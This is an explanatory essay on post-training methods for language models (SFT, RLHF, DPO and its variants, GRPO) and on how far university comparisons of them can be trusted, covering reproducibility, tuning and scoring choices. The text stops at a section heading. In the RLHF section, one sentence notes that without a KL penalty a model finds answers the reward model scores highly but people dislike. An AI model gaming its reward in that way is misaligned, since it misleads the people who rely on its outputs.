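# Can university researchers still produce trustworthy findings about post-training methods?

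## What post-training is and what it means to trust a finding about it

Post-training is all the training after pretraining that shapes how a language model behaves. In pretraining, developers train a model on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the web, to predict the next token. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but is bad at answering questions. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name. It then adds text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI made from the same pretrained model, names Bush, gives his dates in office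 and stops.

University researchers publish many papers on how to improve post-training. They mostly work with models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, while the models most people use are far larger and are trained in pipelines that outsiders cannot inspect. How much to trust a paper depends on exactly what it claims, and it is hard to judge this without knowing the methods in some detail.

### From imitation to reinforcement learning

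Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the training data is now prompts paired with good answers. Developers usually compute the loss only on the answer's tokens, so that the model learns to write answers rather than prompts. SFT includes no examples of answers to avoid.

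A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked as better. In *Lecture 2* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert gives the example of a prompt asking for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One answer names Rayleigh scattering and describes how air molecules scatter short wavelengths more than long ones. The other attributes the color to light, the atmosphere "and stuff". An annotator, who may be a person or another language model, marks the first answer as better.

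In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to many such pairs. This is a language model with a new output layer that gives each answer a single score, $r(x,y)$, for prompt $x$ and answer $y$. Training adjusts the scores until their differences predict the annotators' choices:

$$P(y_c \text{ preferred to } y_r) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

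Here $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. A score gap of 0 means a coin toss and a gap of 2 means an 88% chance. The formula, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, assumes that every answer has one underlying strength, which is convenient and surely not quite true of people. The language model then trains to score well:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

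Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $D$ is the set of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the answers the model writes. The frozen model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a copy from before this stage. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' answer probabilities differ and is zero when they agree. $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Without the penalty, the model tends to find answers that the reward model scores highly but people dislike, because the reward model only approximates what people want.

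This is heavy machinery. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, count four models that the standard algorithm, PPO, must hold in memory at once: the model in training, the frozen reference, the reward model, and a value model that estimates how well an unfinished answer will score. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which came out in 2023, does without the last two. Its starting point is that the RLHF objective has an exact solution:

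$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The best possible model, $\pi^*$, is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied up or down according to its reward. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry formula yields a loss with no reward model in it. For one preference pair it is

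$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters that training adjusts. Each log-ratio measures how much likelier an answer has become since training began.

Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1, the log-probability of the chosen answer has risen by 2, and that of the rejected answer has fallen by 3. The difference is 5, and multiplying it by $\beta$ gives 0.5. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is 0.62, the loss is $-\log 0.62$, or 0.47. This is an improvement on the loss of 0.69 at the start of training, when both changes are zero. But the loss depends only on the difference, so it would also be 0.47 if the log-probability of the chosen answer had fallen by 3 and that of the rejected answer by 8. As Lambert describes, DPO often lowers the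 probability of both answers, the rejected one more, and so may raise the probability of text that appears in neither. Researchers have proposed many DPO variants, including IPO, ORPO and SimPO, that change the loss to fix this or some other weakness.

For mathematics and programming there is a more direct signal. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether the final answer is right or the code passes its tests. The most common algorithm in the university papers, GRPO, samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, gives each a reward $r_i$ (say 1 for right and 0 for wrong), and computes an advantage for each:

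$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If two of eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +2.65. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

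Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives extra weight to prompts on which the answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. A 2025 proposal, Dr. GRPO, drops the division for that reason. Lambert sees a drawback in dropping it, because the model may learn the most from a prompt that one sample in eight solves. Much university research concerns choices of about this size.

### A university paper and a developer's pipeline

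A typical university paper on preference training uses one or two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and a public preference dataset. This is often UltraFeedback, in which a commercial model rated other models' answers. The researchers change a term in the DPO loss, train once with the old loss and once with the new, and report a win rate on a benchmark such as AlpacaEval. The win rate is the share of test prompts on which a language model acting as judge prefers the new model's answer to that of a fixed opponent. These judges have biases, for example towards long answers. The experiment covers one stage of training, and the starting model, the data and the judge all come from elsewhere.

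In 2022 a developer's post-training recipe was short enough to describe in the same terms, but that is no longer true. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the sequence of recipes and finds that they changed more in the year before June 2026 than in the three years before that.

| Date | Model and developer | Stages of post-training |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | InstructGPT, OpenAI | SFT on about 10,000 examples, then a reward model, then PPO |
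| July 2024 | Llama 3, Meta | Six rounds, each with a reward model, filtering of sampled answers, SFT and DPO |
| November 2024 | Tülu 3, Allen Institute for AI | SFT on about a million examples, DPO on about a million pairs, RLVR on about 10,000 prompts |
| January 2025 | R1, DeepSeek | SFT on over 100,000 samples, large-scale RLVR, SFT on about 800,000 filtered samples, a last round of reinforcement learning |
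| April 2026 | V4, DeepSeek | SFT and GRPO for each of more than ten specialist models, then distillation into one |

The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the newest of these in some detail. The larger of its two models has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek trains a separate specialist for each domain, such as mathematics or coding, with its own prompts and reward signals. Where no program can check an answer, the model itself grades it against written rubrics, replacing the usual reward model that outputs a single score. Reinforcement learning trains the model's grading along with its answering. To merge the specialists, DeepSeek trains a student model on answers the student writes itself, moving its token probabilities towards those of the specialist that fits the task. The loss is $\sum_i w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta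 \| \pi_{E_i})$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is the $i$-th specialist and $w_i$ is that specialist's weight. For agent tasks, in which the model runs commands and edits files, DeepSeek built a platform that manages hundreds of thousands of isolated test computers at a time.

Other developers merge specialists differently. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, where the method first appeared, can mix the teachers' token-by-token signal with rewards for the final outcome. DeepSeek instead compares the student with its teachers over the whole vocabulary at every token. For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft consolidates three specialist runs through SFT on their output and then does more reinforcement learning. Because frontier pipelines differ and keep changing, a university result that helps in one could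 be useless in another. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a result would help in the most complex pipelines because, as Lambert notes, their developers have not released the full details. The difference in model size is easier to see. Kimi (2026) announced an open model, Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, 200 times as many as the largest models in most university papers.

Lambert has trained models at Hugging Face and the Allen Institute, and has reason to want open research to matter. Yet he warns in his textbook that published RLHF results are "often noisy and hard to reproduce across multiple settings", and advises readers to consult several papers before believing any one. This is a practitioner's judgement rather than a measurement, but he has had to decide which papers to use in his own work.

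### Reproduction, robustness and transfer

"Hard to reproduce" can mean several things. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) separates them by whether the data and the analysis stay the same. A result is reproducible if the same data and analysis produce it again, replicable if it holds with new data, robust if it holds under a new analysis, such as rewritten code, and generalisable if it holds when both change. For post-training, it makes sense to use slightly different categories, because so much besides data and code can vary, and because these four don't cover whether a finding from a small model holds in a developer's pipeline.

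Reproduction is getting the same result again with the same method, data and setup. It catches bugs, missing details and overoptimistic reporting. Machine learning results can't always be reproduced. Pineau and colleagues cite an attempt to reproduce the results of 255 papers, which succeeded for 63.5% of them. The success rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. Part of that gap may be selection, since authors who knew their results were sound may have been more willing to help.

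A result is robust if it still holds after a change to the seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices), the tuning, the model family, the dataset or the judge. A result from small models transfers if it also holds for much larger ones or for a developer's full training pipeline.

A finding can reproduce, and even hold across seeds and model families, but still fail in a developer's pipeline. Suppose a university group trains a 7-billion-parameter model on a public dataset in which a fifth of the preference pairs have the wrong answer marked as better. The group's new loss gives less weight to pairs where the model strongly disagrees with the label. The model trained with this loss wins 44% of comparisons against a fixed opponent, while one trained with DPO wins 40%. A second group runs the same code and reproduces both numbers. A third group tries other seeds and another model family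 and still finds a gain of about three points. Then a developer tries the loss in its own pipeline, on a model a hundred times larger, and finds no gain, because it had already filtered out nearly all the wrong labels that the loss helps correct for.

No one in this story made a mistake. The university group had found something true about noisy data and, if its paper was like most, had described it as a better way to train language models. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019), which has a similar three-level scheme for medical research, notes that the more widely a study says its result applies, the harder it is to pass the highest level. If the paper had claimed only that the loss helps when many labels are wrong, the developer's null result would not have counted against it.

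Transfer can fail in the other direction too. Two GRPO-like algorithms, GSPO and CISPO, came from organizations that were training very large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. In these models, the ratio between a token's probability before and after an update can fluctuate sharply and destabilize training, and both algorithms reduce this problem. Lambert thinks they matter less in small academic experiments. A university group that tested them on a 1-billion-parameter model might well find no benefit, and its report, though correct, could mislead people who train large models.

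### Four kinds of claim

Pineau and colleagues list drawing conclusions that go beyond the experiments as one reason results fail to hold up. In post-training research, people usually do this by moving from one kind of claim to another that needs different evidence.

The most common claim is that method A beats method B. To support it, researchers must tune both methods equally thoroughly, because an under-tuned baseline (the method that a new one must beat) can produce the whole difference. Pineau and colleagues cite several studies in which new methods lost their advantage once someone tuned the old ones more thoroughly. The claim also needs repeated runs and more than one dataset. Lambert holds that the choice among DPO-like algorithms matters far less than the starting model and the data. If that is right, a ranking from a single dataset may reflect the dataset more than the algorithms.

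The claim that an effect exists is more modest, and experiments on small models can often establish it outright. For example, one careful experiment on one model, with probabilities measured before and after training, is enough to show that DPO can lower the probability of the answer it is supposed to favour. That experiment does not show how common or how large the effect is in other models.

Showing that a particular mechanism explains a result takes more than replicating the result. Online methods, which train on answers the model has just written, tend to do slightly better than DPO. One proposed reason is the falling probabilities. Another is that DPO learns from answers written by other models or earlier versions of the same model. Both explanations fit the observation, so repeating it can't distinguish between them. An experiment has to remove one suspected cause and leave the other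 in place, for instance by keeping the DPO loss but training on answers the current model has just written. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) distinguishes between changing how an experiment is carried out and designing a new experiment to test the same hypothesis. Testing a claim about mechanism requires a new design. Small models are well suited to such experiments, which take many runs.

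The claim that a method will work in frontier models is a prediction, and no number of runs at 7 billion parameters can confirm it. Experiments at several model sizes help if the gain holds steady or grows with size. A test inside a full post-training pipeline is better evidence, though even a gain there may not justify the extra work of using the method. For example, developers kept using DPO in leading models after it had done slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several comparisons, because it was much simpler to run.

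## Controlled comparisons of preference-optimization methods

Since DPO came out in 2023, researchers have proposed dozens of changes to its loss, and most of their papers report that the change beats the original. The papers use different models, data and judges, so readers can't find the best method by comparing their results. A few groups have therefore trained models with many methods under one protocol, and most of the advantages over DPO shrank greatly or disappeared. These comparisons have faults too. One of their most striking results, a ranking of methods that reverses as models get larger, is probably due in large part to a badly chosen setting and a scoring rule.

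### Four ways to change the loss

If $\Delta$ stands for the gap between the chosen and the rejected answer's log-ratios, the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. It keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows, so training is never finished with a pair. Azar and colleagues, who proposed IPO (identity preference optimization), argued that this invites overfitting. If annotators always prefer the same answer, the ideal gap is infinite and the penalty for moving away from the reference model stops holding anything back. IPO sets a target for the gap instead:

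$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

In the DPO example above, $\beta$ was 0.1 and the gap was 5. At that $\beta$, IPO's target gap is also 5, so IPO would leave the gap unchanged, while DPO would keep widening it. The argument for IPO was mainly theoretical.

Meng, Xia and Chen had a different complaint. A model generates text from its own probabilities, whereas DPO trains a ratio to another model's probabilities. DPO also sums log-probabilities over all tokens, so the length of an answer affects its score. Their method, SimPO, drops the reference model, averages over the $|y|$ tokens of each answer, and requires the chosen answer to win by a margin $\gamma$:

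$$L_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c|x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi_\theta(y_r|x) - \gamma\right)$$

They reported clear gains over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts that also relies on an LLM judge.

ORPO, from Hong, Lee and Thorne, merges SFT and preference training into one stage. Its loss is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer plus a term that compares odds:

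$$L_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log\pi_\theta(y_c|x) - \lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} - \log\frac{p_r}{1-p_r}\right)$$

Here $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the two answers' probabilities after averaging over length, and $\lambda$ weights the second term. The method is appealing because one stage of training, with no reference model in memory, might replace two.

KTO, by Ethayarajh and colleagues, trains on single answers marked good or bad, for example by a user's thumbs up. These are far easier to collect than pairs. Leaving aside some weights, the loss is $1-\sigma(\beta(s-z))$ for a good answer and $1-\sigma(\beta(z-s))$ for a bad one, where $s$ is the answer's log-ratio and $z$ estimates how far the model has moved from the reference on average. The loss's shape comes from Kahneman and Tversky's theory of how people value gains and losses. Ethayarajh and colleagues claimed that training on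 single answers could match methods that need pairs.

### Winners that change from table to table

SimPO's advantage appears again in later papers. *AlphaDPO* (2024), which proposes another variant, reports length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 of 30.2% for SimPO and 20.3% for DPO, both starting from Mistral-7B-Instruct. (Length control is a statistical correction for the judge's preference for long answers.) With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the starting model, SimPO leads by only 3.6 points. ORPO beats DPO by 3.7 points on the Mistral model but loses to it by 8.6 on the Llama one. *AlphaPO* (2025) reports similar leads for SimPO on AlpacaEval, but on Arena-Hard DPO scores higher with the Llama model, 34.1% to SimPO's 32.8%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

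Such agreement between papers is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may share baselines. *ConfPO* (2025) retrained SimPO but used checkpoints from SimPO's developers for the other baselines. If those developers under-tuned DPO, every paper that reuses their DPO checkpoint repeats the error. When papers report different results, the cause may be the judge model. *Triple Preference Optimization* (2024) attributes a large discrepancy between its Arena-Hard results and those of the SimPO paper to a different judge model.

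ORPO's results are the most erratic. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares six methods on models with 3 billion parameters. On SmolLM-3B, their average scores range only from 4.59 to 4.94, compared with 4.84 before preference optimization. On Llama-3.2-3B, five methods score between 6.23 and 6.62, while ORPO scores 2.12, a third of the model's earlier score. A drop that large looks like a failed run, perhaps because the learning rate was too high for ORPO's loss. It probably isn't a property of ORPO, which ranks first in other studies.

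### Tuning every method

The most careful comparison so far comes from a company, T-Tech. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) tested eight losses in the same pipeline. They trained Llama base models with 3 and 8 billion parameters by SFT on about 208,000 dialogues, then applied each loss to about 61,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. For each method they tried at least six values of $\beta$ and usually four learning rates, and compared the best results. They repeated the experiment on Mistral 7B and added a summarization task, as well as mathematics problems for Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total.

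ORPO and a close relative, ASFT, skip the SFT stage and have no $\beta$, so the researchers added both to fit the methods into the pipeline. In a preliminary experiment with the 8B model, ORPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 14.8% when applied directly to the base model and 24.1% after a separate SFT stage, about level with DPO's 23.4%. ORPO's original selling point, that one stage is enough, therefore failed this test, although its way of comparing answers held up well. In the main experiment, multiplying the log-odds by a tuned $\beta$ brought further gains of 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. On the summarization task, it raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points. A researcher who left out $\beta$, whether to weaken the baseline or by oversight, could have made ASFT look much weaker than it is.

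The table gives the main results of Gorbatovski and colleagues in percent. The second column of numbers averages each method's three best configurations instead of using only the best. The mathematics column averages six benchmarks on which a program, rather than a judge, checks the answers.

| Method | Type | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 8B | Same, mean of top three | Arena-Hard, Llama 8B | Mathematics, Qwen 14B |
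|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | | 10.3 | | 2.6 | 24.0 |
| DPO | pairwise | 26.8 | 26.2 | 19.0 | 32.8 |
| IPO | pairwise | 28.2 | 27.1 | 19.1 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 27.7 | 27.0 | 21.5 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 28.3 | 25.7 | 20.9 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 23.2 | 22.5 | 17.3 | 30.8 |
| NCA | pointwise | 23.2 | 22.5 | 15.1 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 23.2 | 22.8 | 15.2 | 31.0 |
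| ASFT | pointwise | 20.8 | 20.3 | 13.5 | 30.8 |

All eight methods improve greatly on SFT alone, and the choice among the first four hardly matters. ORPO and IPO lead DPO by 1.4 points on AlpacaEval, but each score has a standard error of about 0.8. ORPO's lead also depends on a single configuration, because the average of its best three configurations is below DPO's. On the summarization task, seven of the eight methods won between 90% and 93% of comparisons, a range too narrow to show much difference between them.

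The paper's summary, that after tuning all methods perform "similarly or worse than DPO", is slightly stronger than these numbers support. Without the length correction, ORPO's win rate on AlpacaEval is 28.6% and DPO's is 23.7%, a larger gap than judging noise would usually produce. But Gorbatovski and colleagues chose the best configurations by their AlpacaEval scores and then reported those same scores, so the figures are somewhat too high, especially for methods whose results vary a lot between configurations, and ORPO's vary the most.

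The hyperparameter search was also not quite equal. At 8B, it covered one learning rate for SimPO, three each for DPO and IPO, and four for each of the other methods. DPO did best at the highest learning rate tried and got worse as the rate decreased, so an even higher rate might have worked better. In the mathematics experiments, SimPO did best at $\beta = 20$, again the highest value tried, and was the weakest of the four pairwise methods. These gaps probably hurt DPO's and SimPO's results a little, and they give no reason to think that DPO's results were inflated.

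Unequal tuning can easily produce a false winner. DPO's best $\beta$ was 0.003 for the 8B chat model and 0.1 for the 7B mathematics model, a thirtyfold difference. Many papers leave DPO's $\beta$ at 0.1, which may well be a bad setting for chat data. If it is, a new method with carefully chosen hyperparameters would appear to win because of its loss function when the real cause was tuning.

AlphaPO is one published method that went through this test. In its own paper, it had a win rate of 33.0% on Mistral-7B-Instruct, ahead of SimPO at 29.7% and DPO at 22.0%. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned it for mathematics, it scored slightly below DPO at both model sizes, with 29.5% against DPO's 30.2% at 7B and 31.6% against 32.8% at 14B. AlphaPO's advantage is therefore not robust to a change of task and model, though this does not refute the original result, which concerned chat and started from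 a model that already followed instructions.

### Pairwise and pointwise losses

The clearest difference in the table is between methods with pairwise losses and those with pointwise losses. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected answers' scores. A pointwise loss pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down independently.

Suppose the chosen answer scores 3 and the rejected one scores 1. With $\beta$ at 1, a pairwise loss of DPO's form is $-\log\sigma(2)$, or 0.13. ASFT's pointwise loss is $-\log\sigma(3)-\log\sigma(-1)$, or 1.36. If both scores drop by 2, the gap between them and the pairwise loss stay the same, but the pointwise loss falls to 0.63. Pointwise training therefore partly adjusts the general level of the scores for a prompt, which does not help rank its answers. Gorbatovski and colleagues think this uses up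 capacity that a model of limited size needs for ranking.

At 8B, pairwise methods score 5.1 points higher than pointwise methods on average on AlpacaEval. Of the 70 ways to split the eight methods into two groups of four, the pairwise/pointwise split gives the largest difference on all four chat measures at this size, so $p = 1/70$, or 0.014, for each. At 3B the same holds on two of the four measures. The test treats the methods as independent, but several share most of their formula. On mathematics, the groups overlap at 7B. At 14B every pairwise method beats every pointwise one, although SimPO leads the best pointwise method by only half a point.

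To test their explanation, the researchers trained tiny networks with one to eight hidden units to rank pairs of numbers, and added a constant to both scores for half the prompts. Pairwise losses had the advantage at intermediate sizes, but with more than four units the task became easy and all the losses did about equally well. The mechanism can therefore produce such a pattern, but it is less certain that it does so in language models. In the 8B chat model the scores varied between prompts as the theory predicts, but in the two 3B experiments the evidence was mixed. KTO, which also scores answers one at a time, was not among the eight methods.

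### Twenty variants at their default settings

Few groups have 651 GPU-days, but Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, did about 240 training runs for roughly $705 of computing time. Li wrote one code base, OXRL, in which only the loss changes between methods. Li used it to train Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The preference pairs came from the models' own answers. At 1.5B, Li trained models with 20 losses, including DPO, using five seeds for each.

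On GSM8K, DPO averaged 49.8%, while ORPO came first with 53.9% and SimPO last with 38.2%. With 19 comparisons against DPO at the usual 5% level, about one would look significant by chance even if all the methods were equally good. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0026. ORPO's $p$-value of 0.013 is above that threshold. Only SimPO differs significantly from DPO, and it is worse. Li concludes that none of the variants improves on DPO and that the apparent gains are noise.

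The data don't support that much. Li writes that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference. But DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and if another method varied as much, it would have to beat DPO by about six points to pass the corrected threshold. If ORPO were truly four points better than DPO, the measured difference would usually fall short of that threshold. Four points would be a respectable gain on GSM8K, larger than the differences Gorbatovski and colleagues found between pairwise methods after tuning. Li's estimate that the loss function is worth about one point is also hard to reconcile with 20 scores that range from 38.2% to 53.9%.

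After the experiments, Li also discovered that the PyTorch component that shuffles training data had always used its own default seed. Runs that were supposed to differ had seen the same data in the same order and produced identical models. Li disclosed this, fixed it, and retrained five methods at 1.5B with three seeds each. The methods ranked in the same order, though SimPO's score fell from 43.4% to 38.7%. In the 20-variant experiment, 12 of the variants still ended with exactly the same loss in all five runs. Yet every variant shows some spread in accuracy, even though the evaluation always took the most probable token and should have given identical models identical scores. The source of that spread is unclear, and the significance tests depend on it.

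The settings matter even more. Every method in the core comparison ran at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and SimPO used $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. These are supposed to be published defaults, but according to Gorbatovski and colleagues, the SimPO paper recommends a margin $\gamma$ of half $\beta$. Li's margin is five times $\beta$. To reach it, the model must give an average token of the chosen answer about 150 times the probability of one in the rejected answer ($e^5 \approx 148$). At the recommended ratio, a factor of 1.6 is enough. Li's settings therefore keep training pushing hard on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, so damage to a small model would not be surprising. On mathematics with Qwen 7B, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the best $\beta$ was 0.1 for DPO, the value Li used, but 20 for SimPO.

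Li argues that tuning each variant is unlikely to change the conclusion. But tuning one parameter improved ASFT by 8.3 points in one experiment and 43.4 in another. The 100 runs show only that, at these settings, on this task and at this size, no variant beat DPO by enough to confirm with five seeds, and that SimPO did badly.

### A ranking that reverses with size

In Li's best-known result, the ranking of methods reverses between 3 and 7 billion parameters. SimPO ranks last at 1.5B and 3B but first at 7B, while SFT leads the offline methods (those that train on a fixed dataset) at the two smaller sizes and ranks last at 7B. If this held generally, experiments on the smallest models could lead university researchers to the wrong method.

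The 3B results are weak evidence. Before training, the 3B model scored 10.7% under strict scoring, which accepts an answer only in the expected format, and 62.9% under flexible scoring, which looks for the number wherever it appears. The 1.5B model, also before training, scored 31.2% under strict scoring, so the strict scores at 3B mostly measure formatting. Under flexible scoring, every method made the 3B model much worse, lowering its score to between 40.6% and 44.3%.

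The scoring rule also decides the order at 7B. These are the scores that Li reports for the original runs, before the repair of the seeds:

| Method | 1.5B strict | 1.5B flexible | 7B strict | 7B flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7 | 55.6 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 49.8 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 52.3 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 43.1 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

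Under flexible scoring, SimPO is the worst of the four preference methods at both sizes, and DPO leads at 7B. SFT still falls from first to last, but SimPO no longer rises from last to first. Li takes SimPO's high strict score at 7B as a sign of unusually good formatting. That may be part of the explanation, but a strict score can also exceed a flexible one when a model writes more numbers after its answer and the flexible scorer picks the wrong one. Both scoring rules are therefore imperfect measures of mathematical ability.

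The 7B runs also use LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed, while the main runs at smaller sizes change all parameters. To separate the effect of LoRA from that of size, Li ran three methods with LoRA at 3B and found almost no difference. But these were strict scores, and the model rarely used the right format, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected. Li lacked the hardware for full training at 7B and did not repeat the 7B runs after finding the seed bug, so each 7B figure is in effect a single run. SimPO leads DPO by two points at 7B, but two DPO runs at 3B with different seeds were four points apart.

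Li's other main finding, that the methods differ much less on tasks they weren't trained on, is easier to believe. At 1.5B, the best and worst of five methods are 19.3 points apart on GSM8K but only 0.54 points apart on MATH, a harder set of problems that none of them had trained on. With 5,000 problems and scores near 27%, each MATH score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the ranking there is uninformative. On three tests of general reasoning, the spread is 0.47 points, and no method changes the average by more than 0.3 points from its value before training. Li infers that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task it trains on. These short runs may also have taught the models little except how to present GSM8K answers. Either explanation is a reason to doubt papers that train and test on one benchmark and describe the gain as better reasoning.

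### DPO against reinforcement learning

The argument over DPO and PPO followed a similar course. In 2024, Xu and colleagues found that DPO was not superior to PPO when PPO was set up well. Ivison and colleagues compared the two across public datasets the same year. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) summarizes this line of work as showing that PPO came out slightly ahead on several benchmarks, and that larger reward models and better synthetic data also helped. Ahmadian and colleagues found that REINFORCE, a much older and simpler algorithm, beat PPO under certain conditions. Spangher and colleagues note that neither Ivison's group nor Ahmadian's explored hyperparameters very far.

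Spangher and colleagues, mostly at Google Research, compared 17 algorithms in over 3,500 training runs. For every algorithm, they tried three values for each of three hyperparameters, after consulting the researchers who had devised the methods. All runs started from Gemma models with 2 billion parameters. The tasks were summarization, with either a learned reward model or a simple rule as the reward, and helpful and harmless dialogue. The top group consisted of DPO, IPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and training on the best of several sampled answers, but did not include PPO.

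The study can separate good methods from bad ones but can hardly rank the good ones. Its judge, a 7B model, was right 70% of the time. If the judge errs equally often whichever response is better, a method that truly wins 60% of comparisons appears to win 54%, and one that truly wins 70% appears to win 58%. With 200 prompts, each of these figures has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the study would often miss even a true difference of ten points. The best runs also tended to use the lowest learning rate tested, which suggests that some algorithms would have performed better with an even lower one.

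These results may be compatible with the earlier ones that favored PPO, because Spangher and colleagues ran DPO online, collecting new preferences during training, whereas the usual version learns from a fixed dataset. Part of PPO's advantage in the 2024 studies may have come from training on fresh answers, which online DPO also does. Li's runs give some support to this explanation. At 1.5B, a version of GRPO scored 58.0% on GSM8K against 49.1% for offline DPO, although it took about four times as long and had no advantage on MATH. At 0.5B, it did slightly worse than DPO. CISPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm Li tested, scored 0.15% at 0.5B, where the model had scored 19.6% before this training. CISPO came from developers of very large models, and its low score here probably reflects a broken run or unsuitable settings rather than the quality of the algorithm.

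### Equal conditions and intended uses

Comparisons under one protocol measure different things depending on what they hold equal. Gorbatovski and colleagues measure the best that each method can do after a long search. Li measures what someone gets from one attempt at fixed settings. A university group that can do only three runs may care more about what Li measures. It might reasonably choose SimPO over ORPO, because ORPO's three best configurations on the 8B model had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, compared with 0.7 for SimPO. But fixed settings are a fair test only if they suit each method about equally well, and Li's did not.

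A common protocol can also remove the conditions that give a method its advantage. KTO's main attraction is that single ratings are cheap, so a fair test would spend the same amount on data for KTO and DPO, giving KTO many more ratings than DPO has pairs. In Li's comparison, which used the same training data for both, KTO scored 50.5% and DPO 49.8%, which is quite good for a method designed to need only single ratings. IPO should help most when annotators nearly always agree, but none of these studies varied the rate of agreement. SimPO and ORPO save memory because they need no reference model, which matters to a group with few GPUs even if the win rate stays the same.

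The comparisons make it unlikely that any of these losses is generally much better than a well-tuned DPO at 3 to 14 billion parameters. They can't exclude gains of a point or two, which is about the size of many published improvements. Gorbatovski and colleagues also limit their conclusions to fixed datasets of preference pairs. Some developers instead train on answers newly written by their current model, as DeepSeek does when it merges its specialists. The comparisons are not much of a guide to whether these losses would differ under those conditions.

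## Repeated runs: how much scores vary by chance

Many of the differences in the controlled comparisons were between one and four points. Differences this small could be due to chance, depending on how much scores vary when the method stays the same. Papers on post-training often report only one training run per method, so readers can't judge this. Since 2025, several groups have measured the variation by repeating evaluations and whole training runs. Gains of a few points on small benchmarks are often hard to distinguish from chance, and at least one safety-relevant behaviour varies far more between runs than scores do.

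### Answers, questions and training runs

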